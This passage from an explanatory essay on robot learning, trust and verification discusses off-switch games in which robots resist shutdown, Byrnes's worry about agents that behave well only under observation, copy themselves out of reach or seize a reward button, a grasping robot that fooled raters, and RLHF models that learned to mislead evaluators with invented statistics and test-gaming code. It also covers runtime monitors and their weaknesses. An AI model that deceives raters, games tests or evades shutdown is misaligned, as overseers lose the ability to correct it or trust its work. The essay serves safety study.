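Byrnes then imagines the outer loop choosing weights for about 100 measurements, although he admits that he is guessing at the details. If every combination of weights would lead a highly capable agent to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing between them doesn't help. In the kitchen example, raising w prevents the shove, but no value of w gives the robot a reason to find out whether the guest wants coffee.

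Engineers can correct a bad reward by revising it between runs, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while they were watching and copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach.

Byrnes doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself, because learning what people want is different from wanting it for them. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. Most people have innate social drives that make them want to fit in and care about others, and language models get many human habits from imitating human text. An agent that learns almost entirely from reward would have neither those drives nor those habits, so Byrnes expects it to cooperate only when cooperation serves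 its goals.

If Byrnes is right, removing human data also removes one of the ways current systems learn to behave decently, and designers would have to replace it. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since some people are both capable and kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

### Answers to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that a defender of Silver might concede that the proposed reward is incomplete but argue that engineers can improve it before agents become capable of catastrophic harm. Byrnes answers that nobody can know the problem is solvable until someone solves it. That is a good reason not to count on a solution, but it doesn't show that gradual improvement would fail.

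Another commenter argues that bad rewards limit capability as well as safety. An agent that learns to write papers that look good but are wrong isn't a useful researcher, so companies will have to fix much of the problem before they can build very powerful agents. Games such as Go avoided this problem because their scores were hard to cheat.

Byrnes replies that a company could get useful work from an agent by giving the agent's owner a reward button. The owner would press it only after confirming the result, for example when money had arrived in the bank and nothing suspicious had turned up. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards might be very profitable, even if its only goal was to get someone to press the button. The method would stop working once the agent could seize the button. The commenter objects that waiting for a person to judge each result would lose much of the benefit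 of automation, particularly for work that an expert can't check.

A third reply is that an agent would be too weak early in training to force anyone to give good feedback. If it tried, it would get bad feedback and learn not to. Byrnes compares this to a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad. A strong program still learns when to sacrifice it, so early lessons don't necessarily prevent a capable learner from finding exceptions.

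The chess comparison is only partly convincing. A chess program can try millions of queen sacrifices in self-play, while an agent that tries to coerce its user may get only one attempt before someone switches it off. The agent could instead test coercion in a world model, but that would require a good model of people. Byrnes's objection is most persuasive for agents that can plan far ahead and understand their users. For a robot that can only carry mugs, the two loops could work quite well.

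### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Another approach is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries to maximise what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. It learns this from what the person does.

An assistance game differs from the two-loop proposal in how the agent treats feedback. With two loops, the agent pursues the current reward, and a complaint changes that reward from outside. In an assistance game, the agent's goal from the start is to satisfy the person's wishes, and a complaint is evidence about what those wishes are, so an agent that blocked it would lose information it needed.

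*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot may resist shutdown even without being given a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while it is running. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

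In the game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot is about to pass hot coffee to a guest who is holding a baby. It estimates a 70% chance that the guest wants the coffee now, which would make passing it worth 10, and a 30% chance that passing it would be a bad mistake, worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

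- If it acts immediately, the average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and the guest always stops a bad handover and allows a good one, the average value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[q(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the person, q(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the robot's best alternative, either acting or switching itself off. If the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

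But people make mistakes, so the next table compares a perfect judge with a guest who chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the coffee is welcome.

| Robot's confidence that the coffee is welcome | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a guest who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The unsure robot still waits for the fallible guest, and would do so as long as the guest erred less than about 46% of the time. A robot that is 99% confident waits only if the guest errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is 100% confident ignores the switch if there is any risk of a mistaken stop.

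Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They use a more realistic model of error than the table does, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

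Δ = σ²E[q′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

q′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices are informative. The second is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. A random press provides no information, so the first term would then be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting.

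### When uncertainty is not enough

Later work supports the central result but shows how much it depends on the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also allow for people who reason imperfectly. They find that the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values, though this uncertainty isn't always enough, as in the example of the guest who errs 10% of the time.

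Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what people want makes a robot less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't just make it as unsure as possible. A kitchen robot that had no idea what guests liked would not know whether to offer coffee or soup.

A programming error can also remove the uncertainty that makes the robot accept a stop. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which mistakes in the robot's model of the reward removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if a programmer forgot that coffee could ever be unwelcome, the kitchen robot would start out certain that it was welcome and treat each press of the switch as the guest's mistake. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. A scripted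 emergency stop comes close if the robot can't disable it.

The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. When it does, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. Suppose the guest is about to switch the robot off while it is moving a pan away from a flame that only the robot can see. The robot might be right to carry on, but the guest can't distinguish it from a robot that is wrong about the flame. Letting them talk doesn't always solve the problem, because limited communication can make the AI defer less.

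The original game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Designers can make an agent accept shutdown without having it learn what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes changing the reward so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, or building an agent that behaves as if shutdown will never happen. These methods might suit a robot that develops alone. But unlike a robot in an assistance game, an indifferent robot has no reason to keep its off switch working.

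### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Close supervision can teach the wrong goal too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for tasks that people can judge more easily than they can define. The agent starts by moving at random. A person watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the better one. The system infers a reward that explains the person's choices, trains the agent on it, and selects more pairs for the person to compare where it is most uncertain.

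A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. The paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

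The method failed on a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, so they preferred clips in which the hand seemed to be in the right place. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

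This robot repeated whatever earned good ratings, and the ratings depended on a camera angle. It learned to deceive people without being given that goal and without needing a human model. The fix was simple because the researchers knew what a grasp was and could see that the robot hadn't made one.

### Models that learn to mislead their raters

Language models provide a harder test, because raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's ratings, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether this improved the answers or only made them more convincing.

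Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions in each. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

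| | Passages, ratings of arguments | Passages, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or picking out supportive quotations. The programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests that people wrote. One faulty program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

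People used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so less effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded correct answers instead of high ratings, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the ratings were the main problem.

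The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the raters had little time. For programming, the reward came from an automatic substitute for human ratings, which gave credit for passing the two simplest tests. These automatic ratings matched human ratings nearly as well as human ratings matched each other, but this part of the study is less direct evidence about human feedback. The results don't establish how often today's models mislead careful experts.

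Raters can also reward a style that has little to do with quality. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Singhal and others, in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer but worse responses. Similarly, if people rated a robot's handovers from video, it might learn smooth, confident movements that look good on screen, even if the guest holding the mug finds them too fast.

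### Which leaves the larger gap

No experiment described here trains the same robot with and without human contact and compares the goals it learns. The answer probably depends on how much of the task sensors can measure. For easily checked jobs such as inserting a memory card, leaving people out of the reward loses very little. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness supports Silver and Sutton here, because a measured outcome is a better reward than a hurried opinion.

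A handover is different because its quality depends largely on the guest. Without human contact, the reward covers only what the designers foresaw. A guest's rating may be biased, but it can show that the robot is too fast or that the guest didn't want coffee. Designers can also make ratings more reliable by giving people more time, a better view or a chance to drink the coffee first, but without contact there are no ratings to improve. For a household robot, learning without contact therefore probably leaves a larger gap in the reward than learning from biased ratings.

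The case for human contact may be weaker when an agent is more capable than the people supervising it, because contact gives it more information about how to win their approval. This is one reason Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep such systems ignorant of people. Yet if Byrnes is right, an agent without that contact would have no reason to care about people. Uncertainty about its goal could make it more willing to stop, but it would need some contact with people to learn what it means when they try to stop it.

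## What makes people trust a taught or a self-taught robot

A guest can stop a bad handover only if they are watching for one, and people tend to watch less closely once they trust the robot. Trust here means willingness to rely on the robot, and calibrated trust means reliance that matches how reliable the robot is.

How reliable a robot needs to be depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a person gains b when the robot delivers a drink properly, loses c when it spills the drink, and gets 0 by fetching the drink themselves. If the robot succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, or

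p > c / (b + c)

Spilling cold water might be about as bad as delivering it is good, so it makes sense to let a robot carry the water if its success rate is above 50%. Spilling boiling tea might be 19 times as bad as delivering it is good, which raises the threshold to 95%. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, an owner who lets it carry the tea trusts it too much, and one who won't let it carry the water trusts it too little. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who trust a robot too little interfere when they don't need to, while those who trust it too much may get hurt.

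The way a robot learned can change how likely it is to spill, or only how likely its owner thinks it is to spill. In the second case, the owner's trust changes even though the robot spills just as often as before.

### Comparing ways of learning

*Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2023) compared people's reactions to four ways a robot can get a skill. From least to most user involvement, these were downloading it, reinforcement learning, interactive reinforcement learning (where a person takes part in the practice) and learning from demonstration. Some participants were in the room with the robot and others took part remotely.

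The degree of human involvement in the robot's learning affected how humanlike the robot seemed but did not detectably affect trust, which depended on whether people thought the robot had succeeded. This is the most direct evidence here, and it suggests that a self-taught robot isn't at a disadvantage in earning trust if it works well. But the robot did only tabletop tasks, and the study could have missed a small effect of the learning method. The success people perceived may also differ from the robot's real success rate.

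The rest of the evidence is indirect and mixed. In an experiment published in 2016, people tended to prefer a robot that could learn, and rated its capabilities higher even if it did the task worse. In a later experiment, people taught a robot to recognise objects over several sessions, and they didn't find it very trustworthy or competent in any session, whichever learning algorithm it used.

Owners may see a lot of learning whichever method the manufacturer chooses. In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) expect home robots to keep learning on site, as do Thomaz and Cakmak. A robot that arrives fully trained might therefore still make mistakes in front of its owner while it adapts to their kitchen.

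### When the pupil fails

Erin Hedlund, Michael Johnson and Matthew Gombolay (2021) studied how a robot's failures affect the people who taught it. Each participant taught a robot three tasks by one of three methods: steering it remotely, moving its arm by hand, or doing the task while a motion-capture system recorded them. The researchers had programmed the robot to succeed or fail regardless of how well the participant taught it.

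When the robot failed, its teachers trusted it less. They also trusted themselves less, expected other people to trust them less, and found the task more difficult. Their trust in themselves depended heavily on what they thought others, including the robot, thought of them.

So the teachers seem to have taken some of the blame for a failure they couldn't have caused. At home, a teacher who did this might record another fifty demonstrations for a robot that needs a new wrist sensor. The owner of a self-taught robot has no lessons to blame and would probably call the manufacturer sooner. However, the experiment compared success with failure, so it doesn't show whether teachers forgive a robot more readily than people who never taught it. Age may also matter. In a separate study, older adults judged the performance of a robot they had taught more harshly than younger adults did.

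The type of failure also affects trust. Psychologists distinguish mistakes, such as carefully making tea for someone who asked for coffee, from slips and lapses, such as knocking over the cup or forgetting to fill it. In another experiment, people watched videos of a robot and after each one bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Viewers judged the robot more reliable after mistakes than after slips or lapses, and they took some of the mistakes for successes.

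Smooth movement can make it hard to notice that a robot has learned the wrong goal. A robot that always takes mugs to the right-hand end of the counter, wherever the guest is sitting, may do it very smoothly, and a viewer who doesn't know where the guest is will think it did well.

In the same experiment, successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability. But one good handover is weak evidence that somebody has fixed the problem, because a robot that fails half the time will still follow half of its failures with a success.

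### The appeal of a small correction

People can be much more willing to use a machine if they are able to correct it. The best evidence comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants knew nine facts about each student and could use either their own predictions or a statistical model's. The researchers told them the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

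The researchers varied how much people could change the model's predictions if they chose to use it. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, including a group that could use the model as freely as they liked. The second had 816 participants online.

| Permitted changes to the model's predictions | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
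| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points each | not tested | 68% |

Letting people change a model's predictions by up to 2 points raised its use from 47% to 68%, although so small a change can do little for a model that is off by 17.5 points. People who took this option changed the predictions by only 1.33 points on average. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could modify the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

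The owner of a tutored robot has the same kind of control. Teaching the robot can raise the owner's trust without making the robot more reliable. An owner who tells it to pour a little more slowly, for example, might become much more willing to rely on it, even if it spills as often as before. Some corrections do make the robot more reliable, as they did for the kart that stopped falling off its track, but the owner may feel just as reassured by those that don't.

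The extra trust was useful in the forecasting experiments because the model predicted better than the participants. Those who could adjust it used it more, made smaller errors and earned more money. Extra trust wouldn't be useful if a robot handled hot drinks worse than its owner. Predicting test scores is also very different from working in a kitchen, and adjusting a prediction takes much less effort than teaching a skill. If the result does carry over, a manufacturer could probably gain much of the same trust for a self-taught robot by adding a dial for pouring speed.

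People don't always start out suspicious of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This fits fairly well with earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. They turned against it after seeing it make errors, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People might similarly trust a self-taught robot at first and lose that trust when they see it make its first mistake.

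### Following a faulty robot

In some circumstances, people seem to care little about a robot's past errors. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people follow a robot on an ordinary errand and then staged a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

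The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All of them followed its directions, however badly it had performed before. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

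The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. What people say about a robot when they are calm may therefore poorly predict how they will act in an emergency. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, which would make following the robot more reasonable than it looks.

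A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment cannot show how trust depends on the way a robot learned. It does show that people can rely far too much on a robot they have not taught. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), by Wagner, one of the researchers, still reports that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations. The original paper, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), advises that such robots must either always work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Only the second is realistic, and it requires the robot to detect its own faults.

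### Motion that shows where the robot is going

A humanoid's appearance can encourage the same overconfidence. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanoid Factors* that people attribute understanding and social skill to a robot that looks and moves like a person, and that trust can suffer when its behaviour falls short. The researchers want humanoids to behave legibly, so that people can correctly interpret their behaviour as it happens.

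Legible motion lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. Suppose a robot is bringing a mug to one of two guests, on the left or the right, and both seem equally likely at first. After watching the start of the movement, an observer can estimate

P(left | path) = P(path | left) / (P(path | left) + P(path | right))

Here P(path | left) is how likely the observer thinks the robot is to start this way if it is going to the left-hand guest, and P(path | right) is the same for the right-hand guest. A direct path may begin almost the same way for both. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observer can be only 55% sure that the mug is going left. If the arm swings out to the left first, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.03, and the observer can be 91% sure. The swing is a less efficient way to reach either guest, but the guests can see sooner which of them should hold out a hand.

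A robot that practises alone has no reason to make this detour, because it takes extra time and nobody is watching. Designers could reward the robot for making its goal clear early, but they would need a model of what people expect from a moving arm. This is a problem for full isolation, much like the private conventions that agents develop in self-play.

More signalling isn't always better. When a robot played doubles table tennis with a human partner, announcing its intentions aloud reduced the team's performance and made the robot seem less safe. Legible motion should help people predict the robot's next move, but it gives them little help in judging whether that move is the right one, and they could easily mistake a clear movement for a good decision.

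### Showing the situations that matter most

Huang and colleagues tried to help people with that judgement. A buyer can't look at everything a robot might do, but in most situations a small change in its action hardly matters. The researchers therefore show people only the critical states, where it matters a great deal. One way to find them is to look for situations s in which

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

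Q(s, a) is again the expected discounted reward for action a. The maximum and the average are taken over all available actions, and the designers choose the threshold t. For a robot carrying a mug along an empty counter, speeding up, slowing down, moving left and moving right might be worth 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78, so the best action is only 0.01 better than the average. If a child's hand is on the counter ahead, the same actions might be worth 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.6, so slowing down is 0.5 better than the average.

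This suits self-taught robots because many reinforcement learning methods already estimate these values. Plain behaviour cloning doesn't, so a robot that has only copied a tutor is harder to summarise this way.

In a first experiment, 72 people saw examples of how a program supposedly played the video game *Pong*, or read that it won 95% of the time. Those who saw it make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less. Leaving a critical state out of the examples was harder for people to notice and had no significant effect on their stated trust. Almost half of those who saw only correct moves would still have taken control in a situation like one they had just seen the program handle well.

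The main experiment used two neural networks that steered a simulated car on a highway. The better one had trained for longer and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other crashed once every 640 and also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Each of the sixty participants saw both networks in ten critical states, in ten states that were random, judging by the design, or in a minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

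People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse driver than from the better one. The other two groups made no such distinction. People who had seen the critical states also tended to say they trusted the better driver more, but that difference wasn't significant.

Seeing critical states therefore improved people's judgement in one sense, since their choices about taking control reflected a difference between the drivers that they did not notice from a minute of watching. It also raised their confidence, making them less likely to take control from either driver, including the worse one. The experiment doesn't show whether this extra reliance was justified, because it didn't measure how many crashes people would have prevented or caused by taking over.

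The method also requires the user to know the task well enough to recognise a bad action and notice what is missing. The robot picks the states using its own estimates, so it won't include a danger it hasn't learned about. The fully isolated kitchen robot might show its new owner a full mug near the edge of a shelf and a wet patch on the floor, and act correctly in both cases. If it hadn't learned that it could injure someone's hand, the owner would have to notice that none of the examples included one.

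## How people can check what the robot has learned

An owner who watches a few well-chosen examples can miss a danger that none of them includes, so the maker has to check the robot more thoroughly before selling it. How the robot got its skill determines what inspectors can learn without running it.

| | Script | Imitated skill | Self-taught skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Every rule | The demonstrations, but not what the network made of them | The reward and the simulator's settings, but not the technique |
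| What they can compare behaviour with | The written steps | What the demonstrators did | The score |
| Likely surprises | A situation that no rule covers | A situation that no demonstration covers | A strange technique, or a high score for the wrong behaviour |

When a robot has learned a skill by imitation, inspectors can at least search the demonstrations for gaps. If every guest in the recordings was standing, they know to test the robot with a seated one. A self-taught robot may have a log of its practice, but the log can run to millions of attempts, most of them by earlier versions of the policy. Even when a self-taught system reasons in words, its reasoning may be hard to read, as it was with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. But both kinds of training produce a neural network, and inspectors can use the same methods to examine either one.

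### Counting failures

The simplest check is to let the robot hand over a mug many times and count the failures. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table assumes 30 seconds per trial and a household that asks for ten handovers a day.

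| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time for one arm | Failures at home if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 10 minutes | More than one a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 hours | One every 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | More than 10 days, day and night | One every 1,000 days |

Robot researchers rarely run that many trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit tests of object handling to between 10 and 60 trials. Sixty trials without a failure give an upper bound of almost 5% on the failure rate, which would only just satisfy an owner who wanted a 95% success rate before trusting the robot with boiling tea. The maker needs a much lower failure rate. If 100,000 households each ask for ten handovers a day, a failure rate of 0.01% still means 100 failures a day.

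The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or above it if the testers overlooked some failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events when a drug trial reports none. Similarly, if testers check only whether the mug arrived, they will count a handover that frightened the guest as a success.

The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the robot will work. If engineers run all 300 in one kitchen, they learn little about how the robot will do in others. Suppose some kitchens have a feature that always makes the robot fail, such as a glass counter. If the robot succeeds in ten randomly chosen kitchens, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of kitchens have such a feature, however many mugs the robot handed over in each.

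Small changes in conditions can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. *ROBOGATE* (2026) estimates that one robot arm's success rate drops below 50% when the friction coefficient falls below about 0.49, so a robot with a good record could often fail with slippery mugs. *Physical AI* describes a simulated benchmark on which moving the camera cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. In another test, researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and success rates fell from above 90% to zero. Some policies repeated the same movements even when their inputs had changed, which suggests that they had memorised the movements.

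Further learning also invalidates the count of 30,000 clean trials, because those trials tested one set of network weights. If the robot updates its weights overnight to use a new coffee machine, it may also change how it grips a mug, and the old trials tested a policy it no longer uses. The same is true of a tutored robot whose owner keeps correcting it. *Physical AI* treats newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release. If each release takes more than ten days to test, a maker with one test arm could approve about 35 updates a year, which is too few for nightly learning.

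### Silver's test in simulation

A simulator makes it easy to observe an agent many times, and David Silver hopes to use one to see how agents treat each other as well as how skilled they are. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says developing superintelligence in simulations will help with safety because people will be able to see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones.

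Repeated tests should be good at revealing bad behaviour. Researchers could let a strong agent control the energy that weaker agents need, and repeat the situation thousands of times with small changes. If the strong agent cut the others off, the researchers would have a clear warning before it had any power over people.

Good behaviour would be harder to interpret. After 30,000 encounters without mistreatment, the upper bound on the rate of mistreatment is one in 10,000, but this applies only to the same agent in similar encounters. People differ from simulated weaklings in many ways, and they can switch the agent off. Silver also wants his agents to keep learning, so the agent that later deals with people would differ from the one that was tested. An agent that could tell it was in a simulation might also behave well only there, just as Byrnes fears an agent might behave well only while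 engineers are watching.

For ordinary skills, engineers can measure how far a simulator's results differ from a real robot's. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) covers how to draw valid conclusions about a real robot from a few real trials and many simulated ones. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe a method called SureSim, which runs some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, then corrects the overall simulated result by the average difference between the two. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated handovers. Engineers repeat 50 of them on a real arm, which succeeds in 80%, while the simulated arm succeeded in 92% of the same 50. The simulated success rate was 12 percentage points too high on those 50, so the corrected estimate is 95 − 12 = 83%.

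This correction can't be made for Silver's question, because the real trials would have to put a very capable agent in a position to mistreat people, and the simulation is meant to avoid that risk.

### Proving a property

Formal verification can cover every situation of a given kind, not just the ones engineers try in tests. Engineers state a property mathematically, and software either proves that the network always satisfies it or looks for a case in which it doesn't.

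Suppose a tiny network sets the arm's speed v, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest hand, in metres:

h = max(0, 2d − 0.1)

v = 0.1 + 0.5h

Here h is the output of the network's only hidden unit, which is zero until its input becomes positive. Engineers want to show that the arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second when a hand is within 0.2 metres. When the distance d is between 0 and 0.2, the unit's input, 2d − 0.1, is between −0.1 and 0.3. So h is between 0 and 0.3, and the speed v is between 0.1 and 0.25. This proves that the arm stays within the speed limit at every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

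Larger networks are much harder to check because each hidden unit of this kind can be on or off. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the software has to rule out huge groups of them at once. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 with a program called Reluplex, proving properties of networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs. Newer tools can handle much larger networks if the question is narrow, such as whether small changes to a picture could change its label. But a vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters, and useful questions about its behaviour are rarely that narrow.

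The property people want to check may be impossible to write down. The tiny network receives the distance to a hand as a number, but a robot with a camera receives pixels, and nobody has an exact rule for which images contain a hand. One method that Wan and colleagues cite allows for errors in a learned vision system, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and close to the training data.

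Even a complete proof about the network's output wouldn't show that the robot is safe, because the motors might respond late or the floor might be wet. Formal verification is therefore most useful for a small component with few inputs, such as the one that decides when to stop the arm.

### Stopping a robot without understanding it

A runtime monitor checks each movement the policy proposes and overrides any that could break a safety limit. The monitor requires a model of how the arm moves and brakes, but not an explanation of why the policy proposed the movement, so it can work the same way for a robot taught by people and a self-taught one.

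For example, it could allow a movement only if the arm would be able to stop before a person reached it. The smallest safe gap is

D = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/2a

D is the distance between the arm and the person's hand, and w is the hand's highest possible speed. The arm moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a. The first term is how far the hand can travel before the arm stops, and the other two together are how far the arm travels.

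If a hand can move at 2 metres per second, and the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs a gap of 0.8 metres to stop before contact. At 0.25 metres per second it needs 0.33 metres. With a hand half a metre away, the monitor would therefore slow the arm, even if the policy had never learned to recognise hands.

Wan and colleagues describe several monitors built on this idea. In one design, every planned movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. If the monitor can't approve the next plan, the robot finishes the last approved one and stops. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff used a similar check in simulation while a robot arm learned to work next to a person. The check also improved the learned policy, because dangerous collisions no longer cut practice attempts short.

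A monitor depends on accurate assumptions and sensors. If a child's hand is hidden behind the mug, the monitor may allow a fast movement towards it. If the monitor overestimates how fast people move, it will reject safe movements. In a handover the guest has to touch the mug, so at close range the monitor must allow contact and limit speed and force instead. Stopping is not always safe either, since a kettle that stops while tilted keeps pouring.

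Some monitors are neural networks, so it is also hard to prove that they work. Wan and colleagues discuss a filter that is mathematically guaranteed to keep a robot within a safe region if its designers can calculate a certain function exactly. In the experiments, the researchers approximated that function with a neural network, which they didn't verify.

Other monitors try to predict failure. SAFE computes a warning score from a policy's internal signals. Engineers could set the alarm just above the scores of 95% of the successful runs in a sample, so that it would interrupt about 5% of good runs in future. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch a failure. The alarm may also become less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) presents a method with guarantees on its error rates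 and tests it on drone navigation and robot grasping. The guarantees assume that the places where the robot will work come from the same distribution as the places where it trained.

### Who decides whether the robot did well

Someone or something has to decide whether each trial succeeded. Wan and colleagues call that person or system a verifier, and they group verifiers by where the judgement comes from.

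| Source of the verdict | What a good verdict asserts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The behaviour looked right to someone who understands the task | Judging is slow and costly, and people disagree or miss things |
| A written rule | The measured facts meet a stated condition | The condition omits part of the task, or the sensors are wrong |
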